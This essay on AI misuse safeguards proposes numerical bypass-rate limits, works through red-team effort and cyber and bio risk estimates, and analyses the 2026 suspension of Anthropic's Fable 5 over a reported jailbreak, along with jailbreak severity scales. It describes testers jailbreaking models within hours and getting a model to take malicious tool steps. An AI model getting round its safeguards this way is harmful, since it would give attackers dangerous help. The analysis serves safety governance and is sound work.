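A more capable model can sharply tighten a limit. If the uplift for novices rises tenfold, to 0.00001, their campaign limit falls from 20% to 2% and their per-attempt limit from 0.45% to 0.04%. If the developer leaves its safeguards unchanged and 20% of novices still get through, novices alone use up the whole budget and the total reaches 0.0038 events a year. If uplift rose tenfold for skilled individuals instead, the total would reach 0.0092.

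Dividing the budget differently between tiers would give different limits. A single limit for everybody would be 2.8%, which is much stricter for novices and slightly looser for the group. Being strict with novices frees little of the budget for the others. If the safeguards held novices to 1%, moving the unused part of their share to the group would raise the group's limit only from 2% to about 2.4%.

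The limits depend on the budget as much as on any other input. HSE's criterion for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people, once in 5,000 years, is ten times stricter than the invented budget and would make every limit ten times lower. If ten developers each used the full budget, the total risk would be ten times what the regulator intended, so the regulator would also have to divide the budget between models.

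If somebody publishes the weights of an equally helpful model, the baseline rises, the uplift from every other model falls towards zero, and the formula allows those models any bypass rate. Attackers would still be better equipped than before, so a regulator also has to watch the total risk.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, treats a safeguard as a delay, whereas the formula treats it as a barrier that an attacker either passes or doesn't. In the paper, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a threshold T of expected harm per year, measured for example in deaths or dollars.

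The developer's experts first narrow a broad danger to one specific pathway and write a list of requests that a person following it would make. The red team then tries to get those requests answered, which gives the developer an estimate of the extra time that evasion costs a novice. An uplift model turns this time into risk. It also needs the number of misuse attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), the chance p(t) that an attempt has succeeded after t days, and the distribution f(t) of how long people keep trying. The risk is:

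R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for the assistant with safeguards. The difference is the uplift. (The published equation for a world without the assistant contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which appears to be a misprint.)

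Safeguards enter through the success curve. If a novice makes Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same r requests take an extra E(r) days, the evasion time that the red team measured. The developer assumes that the novice ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Each has no chance of success until they finish a certain amount of work, and a 2% chance after that.

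| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Average chance of success | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Without safeguards the assistant adds 0.058 events a year, and with them it adds 0.008. The safeguards remove about 86% of the added risk, even though the attack is still possible, because most attackers give up before day 60. If the threshold is 0.002 added events a year, the developer still fails. To meet it, the developer would have to delay attackers until only 2% of them were still trying, so the limit on harm becomes a minimum amount of effort that a bypass must require.

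That result depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which the developer estimates by surveying experts. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 60 days, the added risk more than doubles, to 0.018.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. If it also encourages more people to try, the developer has to raise a. The red team's working conditions are conservative too. Red-teamers may attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Red-teamers also earn bonuses for bypassing the safeguards, hold no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues.

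Under another rule, the developer updates the safeguards against new jailbreaks after every three answered requests as well as every 24 hours. With daily updates alone, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list answered before the next update, whereas the experts judge that a novice could use no more than three answers a day.

### Comparing the estimate with the threshold

The hypothetical developer doesn't release the assistant if its risk estimate is above the threshold. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and may use jailbreaks from the internet and black markets. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, assuming the safeguards suddenly stop working, because it allows itself a month to correct a dangerous deployment. It therefore has to act while the current estimate is still below the threshold.

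The forecast comes from a simulation in which novices start their attempts at random times. A universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and each novice then keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone using an assistant without safeguards. Risk therefore rises gradually as more attempts reach the stage where they can succeed, which gives the developer time to make repairs.

Suppose the developer in the invented example improves its safeguards until it meets the threshold of 0.002 events a year, and a participant in its bug bounty programme then finds a technique that cuts the time the attack takes to 30 days. If 20% of attackers would persist that long, the assistant would eventually add 0.038 events a year, 19 times the threshold. The developer adds the technique to its classifiers' training data, and the red team tries variations of it. If the estimate stays high, the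 developer restricts access to the assistant.

This arrangement handles new evidence better than a test before release, since each reported jailbreak changes the estimate. But the conclusion depends on every step of the argument. *An Example Safety Case* relies mainly on expert assessment to show that the requests are representative, that the model's parameters are conservative and that the assistant raises the risk only by helping novices along the chosen pathway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence in such a conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each claim supporting it. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

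The claim about novices deserves the most scrutiny. In the three-tier example, novices account for only a tenth of the tolerated risk, so a developer that tested only against novices would rely on expert opinion for the other nine tenths.

### Published estimates for cyberattacks

Since 2025, several research groups have estimated the quantities that correspond to N and s. SaferAI's work is the most detailed for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success causes.

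One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to split it into steps that must all succeed. Small improvements at each step can then multiply into a large one overall. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raises every step to 90%, that rises to about 35%.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, then revised them after discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, because collecting thousands of human estimates would have taken too long. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

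AI systems available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so a drafter can't assume that uplift shrinks as skill grows. They also found that AI could raise the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success. N should therefore be an estimate of the number of attackers after the model's release, not a count of past attackers.

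Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model, so b in the formula is 100%. A developer could multiply the added damage by its own measured b to estimate the damage that remains with its safeguards in place. However, they compare this with a world where attackers get almost no benefit from AI, so their estimates cover the effect of AI in general. A developer that attributed that whole effect to its own model would set its bypass limit too low.

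### Published estimates for biological attacks

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable resources, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also carry out the attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He makes separate estimates for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

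In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan the attack. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 estimate is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates. Their median figures were 2,000 and 8,000 deaths.

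Righetti estimates the added yearly risk at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. If safeguards reduce this risk in proportion to the share of attackers they stop, the bypass limit b is the budget divided by the added risk. With the invented budget of 0.002 events a year, b could be 20% at his central estimate and 2% at the top of his range. At the bottom of the range, the developer would need no safeguards to stay within the budget.

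But 0.002 events a year is a very lax budget for an epidemic. With Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it allows 5,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator that tolerated 100 expected deaths a year would have to set b at 0.4% at his central estimate, with a range from 0.04% to 4%. Confirming the 0.4% limit directly would require about 750 recruits to attack the safeguards without a single success.

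*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies a similar method to biology and concludes that the evidence is too thin for a quantitative minimum. Righetti's range supports that conclusion, since it allows the limit to vary by a factor of 100. It can still rule out extreme positions. A developer that accepted a 20% bypass rate for help with pandemic viruses would have to argue that Righetti's central estimate was about 50 times too high, or that society should tolerate far more than 100 expected deaths a year.

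*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters and asked directly about the value of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

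In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove about 90% of the added risk. The survey doesn't show how much of that reduction would come from jailbreak protection, so a developer can't use it to justify a bypass rate of 10%.

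### Unknown attackers and unknown uplift

Critics of numerical limits can say that nobody knows N or s. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biorisk were new and often speculative or limited in their methods. The evidence has since improved, but the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill still make uplift hard to measure. In cybersecurity, attackers don't disclose their numbers or failure rates.

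Laboratory trials do not settle the value of s either. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts that participants made after learning the results of a trial by Active Site in mid-2025. They thought the risk of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory. A drafter who instead assumed a fivefold rise in risk would estimate four times as much added risk as the forecasters did and set a bypass limit four times as strict.

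Using ranges instead of single figures is a partial answer. Suppose N and s for novices could each be ten times higher or lower than the invented figures. If the drafter uses the worst value for both, the limit for novices falls from 20% to 0.2%. But both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each tenfold range is a 90% range that is symmetrical on a log scale, the limit that holds with 95% confidence is about 0.8%. Computer simulations can combine many uncertain inputs in the same way, by drawing random values from each range thousands of times.

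Assuming the worst at every step can make the limit too strict. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A regulator could instead choose how confident it wants to be, publish the range, and update the limit as evidence arrives. It would have to update often, because AI can advance faster than experts expect. Most experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected AI to match the leading virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

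The objection also applies to having no limit. A developer that releases a model has accepted some value of N × b × s, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Uncertainty is a good reason to set a cautious limit rather than none.

### Rare catastrophes

Estimates of very rare disasters can't be corrected in the usual way, by comparing them with what happens. Righetti notes that biological attacks killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, yet he estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year in a world without AI help. These figures are consistent, because if the yearly chance of an epidemic attack is 0.15%, the chance of 50 years without one is about 93%. Even at 1% a year, it is about 61%. Fifty years without an epidemic attack rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above roughly 6% a year, so a regulator could allow far too many bypasses for decades without finding out.

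Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. In the ransomware scenario, a few very high estimates pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their estimates. An average of 1,000 deaths a year could mean about 1,000 deaths every year or a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a million deaths, and many people would consider the second worse. A regulator can therefore set a separate, smaller budget for the most severe events, as aviation and industrial regulators do. It can also require 95% confidence that the added risk is within the budget, which lowers the bypass limit from 20% to 2% under the 0.002 budget and Righetti's range.

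### False precision

The numbers behind the exact-looking 4% limit may be little better than guesses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In Righetti's survey, different reviewers' ranges for the same quantity sometimes didn't overlap.

The bypass limit doesn't have to be more exact than its inputs. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues replace precise probabilities with bands that each span a factor of ten or more. A drafter could similarly replace 4% with a band of 1% to 10% and require tests that can distinguish that band from the next. Righetti reports that many terrorism risk specialists favour combining rough numbers with written judgement because attacks are so rare.

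Rough numbers also help people find where they disagree. Righetti's expert reviewers, for example, gave people without scientific training a lower chance of carrying out an attack undetected than he did, so they can argue about that one input. If a policy says only that attackers must not become "significantly more likely" to succeed, nobody can tell which assumption its critics and defenders disagree on. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that a vague prediction is much harder to disprove than a forecast that damage will rise tenfold, which can be compared with later losses. Being able to check forecasts this way is a strong reason to use numbers for cybercrime, where losses occur every year, but a weak one for pandemics.

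### Gaming the limit, and stating it as effort

A developer that chose its own inputs could pass without improving its safeguards. It could assume few attackers, claim that the same help is available elsewhere, define the disaster narrowly, or assign most of the budget to a tier that nobody can test. The regulator should therefore set the budget, its division between tiers, and the ranges for N and s, with help from intelligence agencies. An independent laboratory should measure b.

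Even an honest laboratory couldn't measure b directly for every tier. The table uses the limits from the three-tier example. It assumes that testers accept a limit only if all of them fail and the result gives 95% confidence in that limit. The last column assumes that an attacker is equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour of searching.

| Tier | Limit on b | Campaigns that must all fail | Working time per campaign | Average search time the safeguards must impose |
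|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 14 | 160 hours | About 700 hours |
| Skilled individuals | 4% | 74 | 240 hours | About 5,900 hours |
| One organised group | 2% | 149 | 8,000 hours | About 400,000 hours |

A laboratory could recruit 14 novices for a month and, with enough money, 74 specialists for six weeks, but it could not assemble 149 separate teams that each work for 8,000 hours. For stronger attackers, a standard would have to rely on the last column and estimate the search time from a smaller number of expert testers.

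This requirement is still hard to meet. The AI Security Institute's team needed about seven hours to find a jailbreak for the most resistant model it tested. If an ordinary specialist took 30 times as long, the average search time would be 210 hours, far below the 5,900 hours that the invented limit requires. About 68% of skilled individuals would then find a jailbreak within their 240 hours, and the model would fail unless account bans and quick repairs stopped nearly all of them. Changing the inputs would let it pass only if the risk allowed for this tier were about 17 times higher or the estimated uplift about 17 times lower.

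A limit on search time covers attackers who look for their own jailbreaks but not those who copy one. The regulator can cover both by dividing b between them. For skilled individuals, it could allow 2% for searching and 2% for copying. The safeguards would then have to impose an average search time of about 12,000 hours, and public jailbreaks could work for no more than about a week a year in total.

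## How serious must one jailbreak be before a model is withdrawn?

A bypass limit describes how often attackers may succeed over a year, but a government that learns of one working jailbreak has to decide within days whether the model can stay on sale. Current policies don't specify how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal. The United States faced this decision in June 2026 and restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a technique that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed scales for grading jailbreaks, but neither determines when to withdraw a model. A sensible test is whether the jailbreak would probably do more harm before the developer fixes it than the withdrawal would. Someone other than the developer should apply that test.

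### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from both.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
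| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the Commerce Department issued the directive, and describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

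Nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from other users. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the directive exactly, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a German company would have lost a tool for fixing its software. The government may have chosen export controls simply because they were the fastest legal power it had.

### What testers had found before the release

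Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

SC Media reported that the institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5 and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, the institute could also get the model to take several malicious steps using software tools, but not to complete a long attack. These times are a poor basis for comparing Fable 5 with other models, because the results were interim, the testing window was short, and the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

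Whether this contradicts "no universal jailbreak" depends on the cut-off for "universal". A technique that gets the model to answer most single questions about exploiting software could count as universal if testers score a list of questions, but not if it must also get the model to complete a whole attack.

Anthropic says the technique that prompted the June 12 directive unblocked less than the institute's jailbreak had. A regulator who thought the release acceptable despite the institute's result would therefore have had little reason to reverse it three days later, unless the new technique was worse than Anthropic has described.

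### What the government and Anthropic claimed

The government's position is known mostly from secondhand accounts. CNAS reports that the administration described a jailbreak that came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. If so, the government objected to the company's response as well as to the flaw.

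Anthropic gave a different account on June 12. It wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it knew of one potential jailbreak shared with officials. It said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive, which showed Fable 5 identifying a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

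Anthropic's fuller account of June 30 named Amazon's researchers as the source and added that, in one case, the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The code matters more than the list of flaws because Anthropic's own categories include exploit development among the activities it blocks. Anthropic still classed the technique as minor, saying it unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. That classification is reasonable if the code was the kind of simple demonstration that defenders write to confirm a flaw, but an outsider would need to see the code to judge.

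Several claims that favour Anthropic rest on its word alone:

- Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.
- The technique exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.
- A new classifier, trained after the report, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.
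- Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

The comparison with other models is the most important of these and the easiest to get wrong. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one once someone has pointed to the right file. If testers showed the weaker models only the relevant code, or let them try many more times than Fable 5, the models would look more alike than they are. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model had or what instructions it received. A fair comparison would give every model the same program, the same budget and no hints.

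The 99% figure also covers only one specific technique, not variations on it. Even against that technique, a 1% chance per attempt would give someone who made 300 independent attempts about a 95% chance of at least one reply. Anthropic says the replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, in which case repeated attempts would gain the attacker little.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, so the new classifier may mainly have changed which model answers rather than what a user can learn, while flagging more harmless coding requests.

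Officials lifted the controls after more than two weeks of review, which is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. But they might have done so because the original finding was minor or because the new classifier fixed a serious flaw. These two explanations imply very different thresholds for withdrawing a model in the next case.

### Would the same standard stop every release?

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

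If any narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, every system the AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 would have qualified for withdrawal. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious, in all of them. CNAS regards jailbreaks as a basic feature of machine learning and argues that governments should respond to each one according to the risk it poses.

The government may have applied a narrower standard. It could have reasoned that a trusted company had reported a working bypass, that the model was exceptionally good at hacking, and that its developer had not fixed the bypass immediately. This standard would not stop every release, since a developer could comply by fixing jailbreaks quickly. A developer preparing its next model needs to know which standard the government used, but nobody outside the government can tell.

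Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Fable 5 jailbreak "alleged", but they consider even limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains dangerous.

Officials might also reasonably treat a narrow jailbreak as a warning of a deeper weakness in the safeguards, but the warning is weak when testers expect to find narrow jailbreaks anyway. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a new model has a deep weakness, and researchers would report a narrow jailbreak in the first week 90% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A report would then raise the chance of a deep weakness to only about 7%. A report of a broad jailbreak would raise it far more, because such reports are rare when safeguards are sound.

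### Weighing the jailbreak against the outage

A withdrawal prevents harm only until the developer would have fixed the jailbreak anyway, but it costs users for as long as the model is unavailable. Let h be the expected extra harm from each day the jailbreak works, F the number of days a fix would take, c the cost of each day without the model, and W the number of days the model stays offline. Withdrawal is worthwhile if:

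h × F > c × W

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. If Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak in two days while still selling the model, the withdrawal would have been worthwhile only if a day with the jailbreak unfixed did more than 9.5 times as much harm as a day without the model. If the model had returned as soon as the fix was ready, the jailbreak would only have needed to do more harm per day than the outage. A government can therefore reduce the harm from withdrawing a model early by stating in advance what the developer must show to resume service.

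For the gravest misuse, rough numbers are enough to decide. A jailbreak with a one-in-10,000 chance per day of enabling an attack that kills a million people causes 100 expected deaths a day, which would justify immediately withdrawing almost any commercial model. But if a jailbreak only helps users find flaws that other models also find, h is close to zero and even a short outage is hard to justify.

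Withdrawing a model has security downsides, because defenders lose a tool and some users move to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic noted that the ability shown in the report is one defenders use every day.

Officials will often have to act before they know h, but they have options short of withdrawal. CNAS lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to people with verified identities. A developer could also send every cybersecurity request to a weaker model for a few days while experts grade the jailbreak. Most users would hardly notice the change. This option would have suited Fable 5, because Anthropic already had a way to redirect requests.

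### Two scales for grading a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale shortly after the controls ended. Its levels are None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 3. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21. Both scales cover cybersecurity. CNAS had proposed its own criteria in June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

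| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous help does it unblock? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | No separate factor | Depth |
| How easily can someone use it? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion |
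| How easily can someone get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, raters score the jailbreak on the four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits something the developer will need a long time to fix.

Capability gain measures how much more the output lets an attacker do than existing tools would. It is lower if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out. Ease of weaponization measures how much skill with AI models a person needs to use a jailbreak once they have the recipe. The draft therefore separates skill in the harmful field from skill at jailbreaking. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist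 work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, while a public one gets full marks.

Adding the scores makes sense because the levels are roughly exponential, with each several times more serious than the last. If a point on any axis multiplies risk by a fixed factor, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that gives modest help but that anyone can use can then rank alongside one that helps an expert a great deal.

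Multiplication also explains why raters stop when capability gain is zero and grade the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other scores, since help that adds nothing does no extra harm however widely it spreads. But this rule makes the whole grade depend on whether raters judge the gain to be zero. If Anthropic's account is right, the technique that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days gave no gain over other models and would be CJS-0. If independent testers found that the weaker models had needed hints, the capability gain score might be above zero, and the other three axes would then count.

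CNAS's depth criterion considers whether a jailbreak works for one question, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out itself. The industry scales don't rate this separately. The AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and for part of a long task after two days. For models that can run an attack with little supervision, depth could matter more than the number of topics a jailbreak covers.

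### What a grade does not settle

Neither scale limits how many jailbreaks of each grade a developer may have open at once or how long it may take to close them. Anthropic comes closest, promising for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. But it sets no deadline for finishing the repair and does not promise to take the model offline if the measures fail.

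Grading jailbreaks one at a time can miss the total exposure. Suppose each grade is five times as serious as the one below, so each day a jailbreak stays open counts as 1 if it is Low, 5 if Medium, 25 if High and 125 if Critical. A developer that leaves 20 Medium jailbreaks open for 30 days each has an exposure of 3,000, which is 12 times the 250 of a developer that closes one Critical jailbreak in two days, although none of the Medium jailbreaks would cause an emergency. The sum overstates the exposure if several jailbreaks unblock the same help. A standard could cap this total over a year and also set a deadline for closing jailbreaks of each grade.

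The grades already appear in claims about new models. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That leaves open how many High ones it had found, if any. A more useful disclosure would state how many jailbreaks were known at each grade, how long each went unfixed, and how much effort testers spent looking.

The developer also has the most to lose from a high severity grade. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks, testing them on models from across the industry and assessing their severity. It also proposes monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Had this process existed in June, officials could have tested the technique on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 themselves. Anthropic has offered some of what the process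 would need, including early government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

### How a rating falls as other tools catch up

Both scales measure capability gain against a baseline that changes over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that leads a model to the flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but is CJS-0 today, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

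Suppose a jailbroken model finds a new kind of flaw in January, a rival model available only to vetted customers can find it in March, and a free model can find it in June. The capability gain from the jailbreak should clearly be high in January and about zero by June. March is harder, because the answer depends on whether "widely available" includes a tool that most criminals can't get. It probably shouldn't, since the baseline is meant to describe what attackers have.

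A rating should also be able to rise. Suppose raters give a jailbreak of one model a zero because a rival's model gives the same help without one. If the rival then starts blocking that help, the jailbreak becomes more useful to attackers, but its rating will stay at zero on either scale unless someone rates it again.

According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique can also count as severe under Anthropic's draft if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. This criterion matters because information can be public and still hard to use. A flaw that an expert could find in two weeks with existing tools is much more dangerous if a novice can find it in an hour.

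### Should a limit loosen when other models give the same help?

The argument for loosening safeguards is that blocking help attackers can get elsewhere prevents no harm. Strict safeguards also refuse legitimate requests from students, programmers and security staff. In cybersecurity, the same help is useful to defenders. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

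A limit set without considering rival models could also penalize the wrong company. In June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 while, by Anthropic's account, models that gave the same help stayed on sale. An attacker who wanted only that help could have switched to one of them in a few minutes.

The main argument against loosening is that every developer can make the same excuse. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and 100 attackers a year each become 0.1 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster with help from any one of the models. Together, the models add 0.1 expected disasters a year. Each company can truthfully say that improving only its own safeguards would prevent nothing, because attackers would use the other four models. If all five improved their safeguards, they could prevent nearly all of the added harm. Measuring each company's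 added risk against a baseline that includes the other four models would therefore excuse all five.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that attackers can also move to whichever model is easiest to break. If every limit were loosened to match that model, the least careful company would set the standard for the others. Careful companies would also lose their reason to invest in safeguards, since they would get no credit for stopping attackers who succeed elsewhere.

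Small increases can also add up. If each new model gives attackers 20% more help than the best one before it, raters comparing the two will see a modest gain each time. After ten releases, the help is about six times what it was at the start. Capability thresholds with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would show this total increase, which is missed when the baseline moves with each release.

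Much of this disagreement goes away if a regulator uses different baselines for different decisions. When an official is deciding whether to withdraw a model this week, the baseline should include everything attackers can get now, even from badly defended products, because the withdrawal won't change those products and the official needs to know how much harm it would prevent. A standard for all developers does change what rivals do, so its baseline should assume that competing hosted models also meet the standard. Otherwise, each developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others'.

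A developer could breach the standard because of a jailbreak that doesn't justify taking its model offline. The regulator could require a repair by a deadline, fine the developer if it misses the deadline, and send the same demand to every company whose model gives the same help.

### Open-weight models

A regulator can require a company to repair a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The baseline for both decisions should therefore include open-weight models. The strength of a limit on hosted models depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

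The AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report used outside data to put the gap between the best open and closed models at roughly four to eight months. That estimate is a year old and describes general ability, so it is weak evidence about any one dangerous task. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said that models including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. There was therefore no gap on that task. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so the gap on the hardest tasks was presumably substantial.

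If open models gain a dangerous ability six months after the first model to have it, good safeguards on that first model give defenders about six months to prepare. A universal jailbreak that appears in the first month and goes unfixed gives attackers the ability about five months early. The same jailbreak in the seventh month gives them little they couldn't get from an open model. A standard could therefore set its shortest repair times for the newest abilities and lengthen them as open models catch up.

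The limit should loosen only for the abilities that open models have matched. An open model that explains known software flaws as well as Fable 5 doesn't justify weaker safeguards against writing new exploits or against biology questions. The developer should have to show the match with an independent test on the same tasks, and the test should account for the skill and money needed to run the open model. Large models need expensive hardware, although attackers may be able to rent it or use a company that hosts the model.

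Publishing weights makes the problem of small increases worse. A company can argue that its open model provides only slightly more uplift than the last one, and the next company can then argue the same from a higher baseline that nobody can lower again. For a decision to publish weights, a regulator should therefore measure uplift against a baseline set at a fixed date, even if it uses a moving baseline to grade jailbreaks.

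## What should a standard require against attackers the safeguards will not stop?

Expert testers usually get past the safeguards, often within hours, so a standard cannot realistically require a low bypass rate against attackers with similar skill and money. It can instead require developers to offer the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, find and close bypasses quickly, and withhold a model if those measures would not prevent a catastrophe.

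### Where the withheld ability sits

A developer can withhold an ability by putting classifiers in front of a model that has it, or by giving the public a model that lacks it. Anthropic combines the two in Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers. But a universal jailbreak of the classifiers would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5. Against attackers who can bypass the classifiers, a standard should therefore count an ability as withheld only if the public model lacks it or only vetted accounts can reach it.

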